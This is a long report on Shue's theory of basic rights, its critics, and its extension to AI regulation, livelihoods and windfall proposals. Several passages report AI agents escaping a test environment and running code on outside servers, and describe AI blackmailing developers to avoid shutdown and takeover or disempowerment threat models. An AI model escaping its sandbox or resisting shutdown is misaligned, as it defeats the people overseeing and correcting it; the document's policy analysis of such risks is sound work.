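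Shue defined security as freedom from murder, torture, mayhem, rape and assault. If the law permits public meetings but nobody stops a gang from threatening to beat anyone who attends, the gang decides who may meet, usually without having to hit anyone. It could use the same threat to take people's money or keep them from voting. Waldron's *Security As A Basic Right*, which sets out Shue's reasoning, describes protection from such threats as part of the minimum that everyone can reasonably demand from the rest of humanity.

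The right to subsistence is more controversial than the need for it, though Nickel notes in *Poverty and rights* that even John Rawls included the right on a very short list of human rights. The first of Shue's two reasons for thinking that other rights depend on subsistence is that hunger and illness weaken people, and someone too sick to leave the house cannot attend a meeting. But this reason does not apply to every right. Tomalty cites the philosopher Simon Caney's objection that a person needs no physical strength to benefit from equality before the law.

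The second reason is that people who cannot feed themselves are easy to coerce. Yonehara's examples are a woman who must marry a man she does not want in order to eat, and workers who are afraid to form a union because they could die if they lost their jobs. The threat of starvation can force people to obey much as the threat of violence can, and it loses its force when subsistence is guaranteed.

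People can also lose their subsistence when nobody threatens them. Shue imagined a fairly prosperous farmer in a poor country who stops growing black beans for local people, grows flowers for export instead and buys labour-saving equipment. The price of beans soars, labourers lose their work and some people go hungry. The philosopher Eric Mack, who reviewed the book in Reason's *Wrong about Rights*, complained that Shue ignored the later effects, since higher prices encourage other farmers to plant beans and the flower trade creates new jobs. Mack may well be right about the long run, but the labourers need food in the meantime, and a guarantee of subsistence would provide it.

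### Hunger and the torture contract

Mark Wicclair objected to Shue that a government could stamp out torture and still let its poorest citizens starve, and those citizens would seem to enjoy the right not to be tortured. Shue replied that starving people would be vulnerable to an offer of food in exchange for limited, non-fatal torture, so their protection against torture would be incomplete. A critic can answer that the government could complete that protection just by banning such bargains.

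The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, whose argument Tomalty and Yonehara both discuss, points out that banning people from accepting torture in exchange for food would harm the people the ban is meant to protect. Someone who accepts such a bargain does so because going without food is worse, so taking it away leaves them worse off. Child labour is a real example. If a government bans it without replacing the family's lost income, children may go hungry or turn to something more dangerous, such as prostitution. Ashford argues that protecting a right should not damage the right-holder's most fundamental interests. If so, the only acceptable way to remove the pressure to accept such bargains is to guarantee subsistence.

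Ashford's version repairs the argument but also weakens it a little. Shue thought that a guarantee of subsistence was part of what it means to enjoy another right. Ashford claims that, given what human beings need, no society can protect their other rights in a morally acceptable way without guaranteeing subsistence. Her claim is enough for designing institutions.

### Three duties

Shue argues that every basic right creates three duties: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from being deprived of it by others, and to aid those who have lost it. For security, people must not assault others, police and courts must restrain those who do, and victims must be able to get help and compensation. For subsistence, a factory must not poison the local water, inspectors must prevent it from doing so, and a public programme must support people who cannot obtain food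 or shelter.

Other rights can have the same structure. In Japan, as Yonehara describes, parents must not keep a child out of school, the local board of education must press them to send the child, and the municipality must help families who cannot afford schooling.

Shue rejected the division many philosophers make between negative rights, which require others only to leave a person alone, and positive rights, which require others to provide something. Under this division, the right not to be assaulted is negative and the right to food is positive. Shue rejected it because each right involves both kinds of duty. A post on Oxford University Press's blog makes the same point about political rights, which depend on police, lawyers and judges. Those services can be expensive, while people who grow enough of their own food may need others only to leave their land and water alone.

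The duties can also fall on different people. Anyone can refrain from violence, but protecting and aiding millions of people requires institutions, and someone has to decide which institution does what. It therefore matters who controls those institutions.

### Participation and the benevolent dictator

Shue's chapter *Liberty* (2020), in the anniversary edition of the book, uses the same argument to show that freedom of movement and participation are basic rights too. Shue used "participation" to mean real influence over the institutions and policies that control people's security and subsistence. This requires more than a chance to comment, but not a vote on every decision that affects someone.

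Shue argued against the "trade-off" thesis that poor countries can probably feed their people only by restricting liberty. Some rulers of those countries and some Western defenders of liberty believed this thesis, but the evidence for it is weak. In a lecture at the Carnegie Council, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) reported that some statistical studies found a weak negative relation between political rights and economic performance, while others found a strong positive one. He concluded that there may be no general relation. This undermines the case for repression, though it does not show that participation helps feed people. Sen's better-known observation that functioning democracies with a free press have avoided major famines supports Shue more directly.

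But suppose a dictator did provide everything. She keeps the granaries full, her police are honest, and the courts punish assault and compensate its victims. Nobody is hungry or afraid. The people cannot vote, organize or sue the government, but they have no complaint about how she treats them.

In Shue's terms they have security and subsistence, but they do not enjoy them as rights. The dictator performs all three duties now but can stop at any time. If she cuts off food to a province that annoyed her, the people there cannot make her continue. Rulers have often turned against part of their population, and there are known remedies for this danger, so it counts as a standard threat. The dictator may also have power over people without using it, because those who know she could cut off their food will be careful about what they say. They are in the same position as the woman in the town without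 police.

One reply is that the country needs limits on the dictator's power more than it needs participation. Rawls thought that a "benevolent absolutism" could honour most human rights while denying its people a meaningful role in politics. An independent court might order the dictator to keep feeding the province, but someone would have to act if she ignored the court or replaced its judges. If the people have no influence over who would act, they depend on the goodwill of the judges or the army instead of the dictator's. Their position is better, since several groups would now have to fail them at once, but they still cannot defend it themselves.

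Participation does not fully protect people, because a majority can vote to withdraw support from a minority such as the Navajo. Shue's argument therefore makes participation necessary but not sufficient.

Shue's argument also leaves open how much participation people need. Mack mocked the idea as vague. In *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?*, Joshua Cohen argues that justice requires democracy but that human rights, which demand less, do not. Human rights secure a person's membership in a society, and Cohen thinks a society can treat people as members without giving them equal political power. Shue's argument is compatible with much of this, because it requires influence strong enough to defend security and subsistence. Unequal influence might sometimes be strong enough, but the dictator's subjects have no influence at all.

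### Pogge's kidnapped citizen

In 2009 the philosopher Thomas Pogge offered a counterexample to the claim that all rights depend on the basic ones. Kidnappers hold a man for ransom, beat him and give him no food or water. He has no security, subsistence, freedom of movement or part in politics. But his country's constitution forbids the government to take away anyone's nationality arbitrarily, its courts enforce this, an international court monitors compliance, and no citizen has lost theirs this way for a long time. The kidnappers have no interest in his nationality. Pogge concludes that the man fully enjoys his right not to be arbitrarily deprived of his nationality while lacking everything Shue calls basic.

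Yonehara replies that having a thing differs from enjoying it as a right. The example works only if the man lacks security *as a right*, and being kidnapped does not prove that he lacks it. If the police are looking for him and the courts will punish the kidnappers, he still has a guarantee of security, though it failed this time. He would lack the right only if he lived where no institution prevented kidnapping or helped its victims.

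In such a country his nationality would not be safe. The kidnappers could take his identity papers and sell him abroad. According to guidance from the United Nations refugee agency, victims of trafficking may become stateless in practice if they cannot prove their nationality and their own government does not help them. The man still has his nationality, but he could lose its protection whenever the kidnappers change their plans.

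Pogge could change the example again, to a country that ignores violence at home but promptly replaces stolen papers and brings trafficked citizens back. Such a country is conceivable, so Shue's claim is hard to defend as a logical truth. It is much easier to defend as a claim about how real societies work, because a government that lets gangs starve and beat its citizens is unlikely to replace their stolen papers or bring them back if they are trafficked.

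### Who has to protect whom

Mack's main complaint was that Shue had built his conclusion into his definition of a right. If a right includes a guarantee, one person's right not to be murdered gives everyone else a duty to stop murderers as well as a duty not to murder. Mack thought this would mean that all of us must defend "everyone everywhere", and that failing to defend someone is as bad as attacking them. In 2004, the philosopher Andrew Cohen also questioned whether rights must impose positive duties that others may enforce.

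Part of this criticism misreads Shue. He separated the duty to avoid depriving people from the duty to protect them, and someone can hold that both exist without thinking that a negligent police officer is as bad as a murderer. Institutions can also do most of the protecting, so an individual's share may be to pay taxes and support those institutions. In his notes, Shue adds that he reached the definition through a detailed study of security, subsistence and liberty, rather than starting from it as a premise. Kiper defends Shue similarly, arguing that Pogge, Cohen and another critic, Michael Payne, misconstrue the theory, and that it sets a minimum threshold for human dignity without demanding too much.

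Tomalty is more sympathetic to Shue than Mack is but thinks his argument still has a gap. Someone could accept that people have a right not to be assaulted but deny that they also have a right to be protected from assault. Step 2 would then fail, because needing something in order to *enjoy* a right securely would not give anyone a right to it.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects that a right nobody in particular has to honour is not really a right. Everyone can refrain from assaulting everyone else, so each person has a claim against all others not to be assaulted. But nobody can feed all the hungry people in the world, so until some institution assigns the work, a hungry person cannot point to anyone in particular who owes them food.

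Tomalty accepts O'Neill's objection for moral rights that people hold as human beings, but not for legal rights. Laws can assign duties to particular states and agencies, and legal human rights exist partly to help people enjoy their moral rights. If people have a moral right to something and need subsistence to enjoy it, there *ought to be* a legal right to subsistence. Green's *Criticisms of Shue* (2007), a set of university course notes, adds the simpler point that people naturally address welfare rights to the state, and it is not obvious why this should make those rights less genuine. O'Neill's objection is therefore a reason to build institutions that can bear the duties.

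Those institutions might have to be very large. In *Shue on Basic Rights*, Woodward (2002) defends the argument for subsistence against one kind of criticism but says that it proves too much. If everyone has these rights, including people whose own governments neglect or attack them, some authority must be able to protect them from those governments. Woodward concludes that Shue is committed to a right to a world government and a duty to establish one. But a world government would need coercive power, which would threaten other rights that Shue's argument supports, so no institution could guarantee all of them together.

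Shue's text offers a partial answer, because it allows local, national and international institutions to share the work of protecting basic rights. A town can run clinics, a state can run the police, and a treaty body can deal with pollution that crosses borders, so a single world government is unnecessary for most purposes. This answer is less convincing where the danger comes from a powerful state, since any body able to stop that state would itself be dangerous. Shue's right to participation would apply to that body too, which reduces the danger but does not remove it.

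### Applying the theory to AI

Shue developed the theory without AI in mind, so applying it to companies and governments that control advanced AI extends it. The most direct consequence is that promises are not enough. In his notes, Shue criticizes a policy panel that endorsed a right to food, shelter and medical care "when resources are available", and asks whether anyone would have to make an effort to find the resources. A company's pledge to share its profits or to stop if its models become dangerous raises a similar question, because it becomes a guarantee only when somebody other than the company has the duty and the power to enforce it.

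All three duties need someone to perform them. The table applies them to two dangers.

| Duty | Hackers use an AI model to attack a hospital | AI takes over a translator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid depriving | The developer does not release abilities that it cannot keep from attackers | Employers and governments do not cut off people's only income with nothing to replace it |
| Protect | A regulator tests the model and can block its release | The law requires notice and a plan for those who lose their work |
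| Aid | Public services restore the hospital and compensate patients | The translator can claim an income or a new livelihood by law |

The voluntary White House Accord covers parts of the first two duties for the hospital and none of the three for the translator.

It is less clear whether the theory covers the worst dangers of AI. Unemployment and cyberattacks are standard threats by any reading, but an AI that escapes human control and kills most people has never existed, so it is hard to call it common. A strict reading of Shue's definition would leave it out. That would be strange, because a society would then have to guard against burglary but not against a foreseeable, preventable catastrophe. It seems better to treat "common" as excluding far-fetched dangers, and then to argue about whether this one is far-fetched. Shue's later work gives some support for a broad reading. The title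 of an essay on climate change states that future human rights "generate urgent present duties", although much of the harm has yet to happen.

The right to participation applies to any body that controls people's security or subsistence. Most technology companies do not, so the theory gives the public no claim to influence the design of a photo app. But if a few AI companies came to provide most of a country's income, or could decide whether its hospitals and power stations were safe from attack, their position would resemble the dictator's. Even if they were careful and generous, people would depend on their staying that way. Shue's argument does not require everyone to vote on a company's decisions, and people might have enough influence through a legislature able and willing to regulate it. The programmer in Manila has no such influence over an American company, so Woodward's problem arises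 again.

Shue also ranks rights when they conflict. A government may limit a non-basic right to secure a basic one, but not the reverse, because without the basic right people could not enjoy the other either. Inspections that protect people from attack would therefore take priority over a developer's trade secrets. But basic rights do not outrank each other. Shue called their enjoyment "an all-or-nothing matter" because each depends on the rest. This counts against the modern argument, related to the trade-off thesis, that a few people should control AI without interference because they will make everyone rich sooner.

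Conflicts over health are harder. The patient in Lima whom a new drug might save and the patient in Nairobi whose hospital might be disabled by hackers could both die. But Shue's list of basic rights includes protection from violence and only minimal preventive health care, so a treatment that does not exist yet falls outside it. If the two claims conflicted, protecting the patient in Nairobi would take priority under Shue's theory, even if delaying the drug led to more deaths than the attack would. A defender of faster development could reasonably object that dying of a curable disease ends a person's enjoyment of every right as surely as violence does.

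## From the right to life to a duty to regulate AI

Shue's account of security is a moral argument, so it does not legally bind governments. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that governments already have a similar duty under international law. Human rights treaties require states to protect people's lives as well as to refrain from killing. The precautionary principle holds that when an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against it. The paper argues that together these oblige states to regulate AI now, even though scientists disagree about whether it could cause human extinction.

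In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told UN News (2026) that scientists cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it improves.

### The duty to protect life

The main treaty on the right to life is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids states from taking life arbitrarily. This prohibition would apply to a military AI programme but not to a private company, because human rights treaties do not bind companies directly. The United Nations (UN) asks businesses to follow its principles on respecting human rights, but these are not legally binding.

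The duty to protect closes much of this gap, because it requires states to control dangers that come from others. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, wrote in General Comment 36, its 2018 interpretation of the right to life, that the duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats". A state can violate it even if nobody dies. African judges adopted the same standard in a ruling published by IHRDA, a human rights institute. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters too, so the duty should apply whether a threat comes from a company, a hacker or an AI that nobody controls.

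Courts have sometimes required more than a foreseeable risk. In *Osman v. United Kingdom*, a case about police protection, the European Court required a "real and immediate risk" to particular people, a test that a disputed risk of extinction would not meet. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on cases about dangerous activities, such as running a rubbish tip or a reservoir near people's homes. In those cases, the court expects a state to regulate licensing, operation and supervision before anyone is hurt, and to make safety measures compulsory. A voluntary agreement like the White House Accord would not be enough, although the court has no authority over the United States.

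These cases give only partial support to a duty to prevent extinction. The rubbish tip case concerned a methane explosion that killed 39 people in Istanbul in 1993. Experts had warned of the danger two years earlier, and it was well known that methane can explode. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the Human Rights Committee considered what rising seas might do to a group of islanders in 10 to 15 years. The Committee was willing to look that far ahead, but it found no violation of their right to life, partly because that period gave Australia time to protect them.

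Other AI dangers are easier to foresee. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment. They ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, as Katanich reports in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*. Since that incident, a similar attack on a hospital is a reasonably foreseeable threat to life. The argument from the right to life is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for extinction, the danger Druzin and colleagues wrote about.

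### Whether precaution is a rule of law

Small island states pressed for precaution in the climate negotiations. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," Vanuatu's ambassador told the other delegates in 1991. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

Druzin and colleagues claim that precaution has since become a general principle of international law, which would bind states whether or not they had signed a treaty about it. They cite treaties on the climate, the oceans, biodiversity and chemicals, as well as a 2011 opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The tribunal's judges saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, the unwritten law that states come to accept through practice.

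Druzin and colleagues point to a trend that is not yet a rule, and their footnotes include contrary authorities. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, precaution applied only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues reply that environmental law was always partly about protecting human life, and that states already use precaution in public health. This is a good reason to extend the principle to AI, but it does not show that states have accepted the extension.

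It is also unclear what the principle requires. Lawyers use three versions of it, which would have very different effects on AI.

| Version | Effect on AI | Legal support |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution permits action | A state may restrict a model on the strength of a respectable minority of scientists | Strong in trade law on health and safety |
| Precaution requires care | A state must investigate plausible dangers and take reasonable steps against them | Good in environmental law |
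| Precaution reverses the burden of proof | A developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it | Weak; the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in a 2010 case about pulp mills |

Druzin and colleagues concede that the third version does not have enough international support, but they find it logical for AI because developers know most about their own products. They would keep a product off the market until its potential harms are "fully understood". Since they stress that nobody can predict what a very advanced AI would do, this requirement could amount to a ban. It would also come too late for a system that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

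The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has made a more modest proposal. In an interview with UN News (2026), he compared AI with medicines, which companies test for a long time before selling them, and called for human rights impact assessments when companies design and market AI. A report his office published in June 2026 applies the precautionary principle to government uses of AI in areas such as policing, border control, welfare and war. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report recommends that states not deploy AI in these areas if they cannot reduce the risks effectively. That recommendation would not stop a company from training a more capable model.

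### The climate opinions as precedent

International courts have already combined precaution with duties to protect people in their advisory opinions on the environment. These opinions are highly authoritative interpretations of the law, but they do not bind states as a judgment would. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that states must take precautions to protect the right to life from serious and irreversible environmental damage. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must also take precautions when controlling greenhouse gas pollution of the oceans, without waiting for scientific certainty.

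The broadest opinion came from the International Court of Justice. Ramiro (2022), in *Would it make sense to use human rights law against catastrophic risks*, quotes the question 18 countries proposed asking the court about what states must do to protect the climate for "present and future generations". In July 2025, after Druzin and colleagues published their article, the court answered that every state has a duty under customary international law to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate system. It added that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions.

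This last point helps the case for regulating AI, since private companies build most frontier models. But the judges could rely on decades of climate science that governments had reviewed and approved. They used precaution to deal with the remaining uncertainty about how bad the damage would be and when it would come. Judges in an AI case would have to decide how much weight to give a danger that some experts think does not exist.

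Climate treaties also give judges a standard for assessing a government's conduct, such as the temperature goal in the Paris Agreement. The closest equivalent for AI is a Council of Europe convention adopted in 2024, which Druzin and colleagues criticize for not specifically addressing the risk of extinction. The climate opinions are therefore a good precedent for requiring states to investigate and regulate AI, but a poor one for requiring a particular measure, such as a limit on training.

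### People outside the state's territory

A patient in a Nairobi hospital has no vote in the United States, but the United States might still have a duty to protect him if hackers use an American model to attack the hospital. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) quotes a passage of General Comment 36 that extends a state's duty to people abroad if the state's activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Another passage of the comment applies the same test to companies based in the state. The Inter-American Court reached a similar conclusion about environmental damage that crosses borders.

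The patient would have difficulty showing that the effect was direct, because the hackers decided for themselves to attack. The link would be clearer if an American company's AI escaped and disabled the hospital without anyone's instructions.

Some states and courts reject duties of this kind. The US government has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people who are both in its territory and under its jurisdiction. In 2024 the European Court dismissed a climate case by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries, ruling that the effects of those countries' emissions in Portugal did not bring the six under their jurisdiction.

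### Who could enforce the duty

Druzin and colleagues prefer human rights law to precaution alone because human rights bodies already hear complaints. But these bodies have the least power over the two countries where most frontier AI companies are based. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but never accepted the individual complaints procedure, and it declared that the treaty's main articles would not be enforceable in its courts without further legislation. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Neither country accepts the jurisdiction of a regional human rights court.

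The Committee can still question and criticize the United States in its periodic reviews. Druzin and colleagues hope that damage to a government's reputation will add pressure, and they argue that the right to life binds every state as customary law. But a government that believes it is in a race for AI may accept some criticism in order to win.

National courts may offer more. According to UN News (2025), Türk noted that judges in Brazil, Britain, the United States and elsewhere had recently found that companies can be held accountable for human rights abuses linked to their business. Druzin and colleagues argue that if an AI kills people, states must investigate and prosecute those responsible, and that developers who knowingly proceed despite a grave risk should bear greater responsibility. They admit that this would be pointless after human extinction, though the prospect of prosecution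 might make developers more careful beforehand.

Where such claims are possible, people can demand that a government explain what it has done to protect them. This is closer to Shue's idea of a guarantee than a company's promise is, because the government owes it to them. But such a claim gives them no vote on whether anyone should build the technology. Judges decide whether the government has done enough, and usually let it choose the means. A government could meet its duty by licensing a project that most of its citizens oppose. The June report from Türk's office also recommends meaningful public participation in AI governance, but that would need separate institutions.

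### Türk's call for red lines

Türk opened a session of the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026 and said he shared the concern of people in the industry that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity". Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, asked the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on red lines, and called for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. He complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI, without naming them or their companies.

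He did not define the red lines, but he called an AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. A rule based on this would limit an AI's capabilities. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* contrasts such a rule with the prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act, which cover uses such as social scoring.

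Türk followed the speech with an open letter to governments and companies on 14 September. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk* (2026), he wrote that states hosting frontier companies have a "particular obligation" to make them act responsibly. He said these states should require companies to report serious incidents and should verify what AI systems can do. He added that people now entering adulthood will live with the consequences of these decisions without having had a say in them. He also warned that AI failures could leave whole populations without drinking water or heating, threatening their subsistence as well as their security.

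Neither the companies nor the American and Chinese governments appear to have answered Türk directly. They were reacting to an essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published two days before the letter. The essay called for slower development, outside evaluation of models and cooperation between governments, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with it. Türk also welcomed the proposal, but wrote that self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient".

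Trump and other Republicans opposed a slowdown. According to Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ*, a Greek news report, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's proposal as a tactic to preserve the American lead, while China's foreign ministry asked for cooperation. In the White House Accord later that month, the companies voluntarily agreed to external auditors, which were part of what Türk wanted.

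The Human Rights Council cannot bind states. In 2025 a separate campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, but they had not done so when Türk spoke. In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments for a global framework within a year.

### Delayed cures and other rights

Precaution can also lead to deaths. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are substantial and certain while its existential risks are disputed, so governments should wait to regulate until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that under the Rio Declaration, precautionary measures should be cost-effective, meaning that they achieve a given level of safety at the lowest cost, but their benefits need not exceed their costs. They also cite Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, who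 accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

However, the right to life protects people on both sides of this dispute. General Comment 36 lists AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria and widespread hunger among the threats that states should address, and UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to protect life and health. The patient in Lima can at least argue from the Covenant, though not from Shue's list of basic rights, that her government should not block a new drug.

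Extinction would kill her too, so a sufficiently likely catastrophe would outweigh the harm of delay. But then the case for delay depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and precaution was supposed to let governments act without settling that question. Measures that cause little delay, such as incident reports and security tests, create much less conflict than a long pause.

Regulation can also interfere with other rights. Requiring a licence to publish a model's code may restrict researchers' freedom of expression, and checks on who uses powerful models may invade privacy. Human rights law allows such limits only if they are lawful, necessary and proportionate, which favours narrow rules.

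One commenter on Ramiro's post expected people to abuse any new right not to die from AI. The commenter imagined a news story from 2029 in which local campaigners delay a British chip factory by five years because planners had not considered existential risk. Ramiro replied that judges might stop research whose dangers they can understand, especially if it has already caused harm, but probably not technological development in general. If so, a court is more likely to restrict a model that has already helped hackers attack a hospital than to stop a company from training its successor.

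## Securing a livelihood if AI replaces most work

A programmer in Manila who loses her work to an AI system has a weaker claim under the right to life than a patient whose hospital is shut down by hackers, because nobody has attacked her. But most adults live on wages, so a technology that could do nearly all paid work would threaten most people's subsistence at once. It might also weaken their say, because governments and companies listen to workers partly because they need them. Whatever replaces wages has to be enough to live on, and it has to continue after the people who depend on it have lost the power to demand it.

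### How people could lose income and influence together

A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Governments also need workers, whose wages they tax, and soldiers who will follow orders. This dependence gives people some influence even where there are no elections.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove citizens' influence over the state without any system rebelling or anyone seizing power. Companies replace workers when AI becomes cheaper and better, and a company that refuses loses business to its competitors. As wages shrink, the state comes to rely on revenue from AI instead of taxes on people's earnings, and it can also use AI for administration, policing and war. It can then neglect its citizens with few consequences. The paper compares this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and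 need less cooperation from their citizens. Co-author David Duvenaud told Wiblin in an interview that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete with each other.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence falls, although they may live better than before. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs. A government could try to prevent absolute disempowerment by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, but citizens' dependence on that income would give the state a new means of controlling them. They would resemble the subjects of Shue's benevolent dictator, who are well fed but have no way to make her keep providing for them.

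Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people would still have income after wages ended. If machines did all the work, the money would go to the machines' owners, who are people, and governments could tax anything the AI systems themselves earned. Davidson finds it hard to see how presidents and chief executives would lose control of AI systems that did what they wanted. He guesses that, with such systems, humanity as a whole is about ten times less likely to lose control than to face extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with harmful aims of its own. This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but someone who owns no capital would lose her income and influence either way.

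Retired people are a partial counterexample. Few employers need them, yet democracies pay them pensions and politicians compete for their votes. But they acquired their pension rights while employers did need them, and today's workers support those rights partly because they expect to retire too. If nobody worked, a new generation would have no such history to appeal to.

The scenario also includes very little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that it contains only feedback that makes the danger worse and leaves out conflict and collective action. People also respond to what they expect, as when a rumour starts a run on a sound bank, so political upheaval over AI could come long before AI replaces most workers. Some resistance has already begun. A growing number of US jurisdictions are approving bans on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's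 *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*.

Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond once people understand it better. That is true of many problems, but here workers who wait for conclusive evidence may have less power to act on it, because a strike puts pressure on employers only while they need the strikers.

### Labour's share of US income in 2026

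The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. It fell to 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The third-quarter figure was 53.0%, which The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) also describes as a record low. The share probably did not rise between the two quarters, since the Bureau had revised its second-quarter data in the meantime. The series covers non-farm businesses, which produce about 76% of US output, and the Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector.

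A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income (the total income from production in the country), has also fallen, to 49.6% in the third quarter. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Kulveit and colleagues mention a historically stable share of about 60%, but they use a different measure, so comparing it with either figure would exaggerate the decline.

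These figures do not show how much of the decline is due to AI. The broader measure peaked at about 58% around 1970, long before modern AI. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to globalization and weaker unions, and lists AI only as a possible recent factor. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, told the Wall Street Journal that the main reason was that workers lacked the leverage to raise their wages.

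If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, total hours worked should be falling. They rose slightly in the third quarter, and layoffs in September were little changed. AI could still lower labour's share of national income without replacing anyone, because the AI boom raises technology companies' profits. It could also be eliminating jobs in a few occupations while others grow. Owners already receive an unusually large part of US income, which makes it more important to know who they are.

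### Who would pay, and who could stop paying

Few governments are developing specific policies for a large economic disruption caused by AI, according to the Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*. Most ideas for such policies come from researchers, companies and individual politicians.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Does it cross borders? | Who can cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
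| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign it | People or projects chosen by a distributor | Yes | The company, if nobody can enforce the contract |
| National wealth fund | AI companies or taxpayers | Citizens or residents of one country | Usually not | The country's legislature |
| Universal basic income | Taxpayers | Everyone in one country | Usually not | The country's legislature |
| Global dividend | Companies or governments that agree to contribute | Everyone, or the poorest first | Yes | The contributors, or the state where the money is |
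| Wider ownership in advance | Governments, companies or the new owners | The new owners | It can | The state, and owners can sell |

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that companies promise donations that grow with their profits. The schedule would work like income tax, except that the brackets would depend on the size of the world economy.

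| Part of the company's profit, as a share of world output | Rate on that part |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

At today's world output of very roughly $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed $120 billion, and the 20% rate would begin at $1.2 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy might produce $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit, with $24 billion coming from the second bracket and $464 billion from the third.

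They argue that directors could lawfully sign because US courts judge a gift by its expected cost when the company promised it. If a company has a 1% chance of reaching that profit and then pays the same amount every year, the promise costs it about $650 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable for a small company but eventually brought in more than $5 billion.

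The same reasoning makes the clause harder to sign as AI improves. Leading AI companies are now worth more than $1 trillion, so their directors may no longer see a windfall as a 1% chance, and the promise would cost shareholders much more. Jason writes in *The Intelligence Dividend*, a proposal to revive the clause, that it has "mostly sat on the shelf".

The clause's main advantage over a tax is that the money can go to people anywhere. It also requires only a willing company, not a political majority. But O'Keefe and colleagues admit that companies might avoid paying through accounting tricks or might break the contract, and that the clause alone probably could not prevent a breach.

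Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* that a company with profits above 1% of world output might be able to overturn or ignore its promise to pay. For comparison, the revenue of the Bell telephone monopoly, which the US government later broke up, peaked at about 0.4% of world output. Huang and Manning think governments would probably break up or nationalize an AI company before it reached the clause's thresholds, so the company might never owe the money. If governments could not restrain the company, they probably could not make it pay either.

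They also say that a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would donate only 1.81% of those profits. This is a mistake, because 1.81% is the donation's share of world output. The company would donate about 18% of its profits, which is a large sum, but its owners would still keep most of the profits.

The clause is a weak guarantee for someone with no political influence. A patient in Nairobi would not be a party to the contract, and unless it gave her a right to sue, she would have to rely on the distributor to enforce it.

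### Public wealth funds in 2026

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns. On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create one from AI companies' shares. The bill would give the public half of the largest AI companies in the United States, according to his Senate office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Companies with at least $200 million in yearly revenue would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock instead of cash. The tax would also apply to new AI companies that reached that size, according to Newsday (2026). A company with other businesses would give up shares only in its AI business, as Broadband Breakfast reports.

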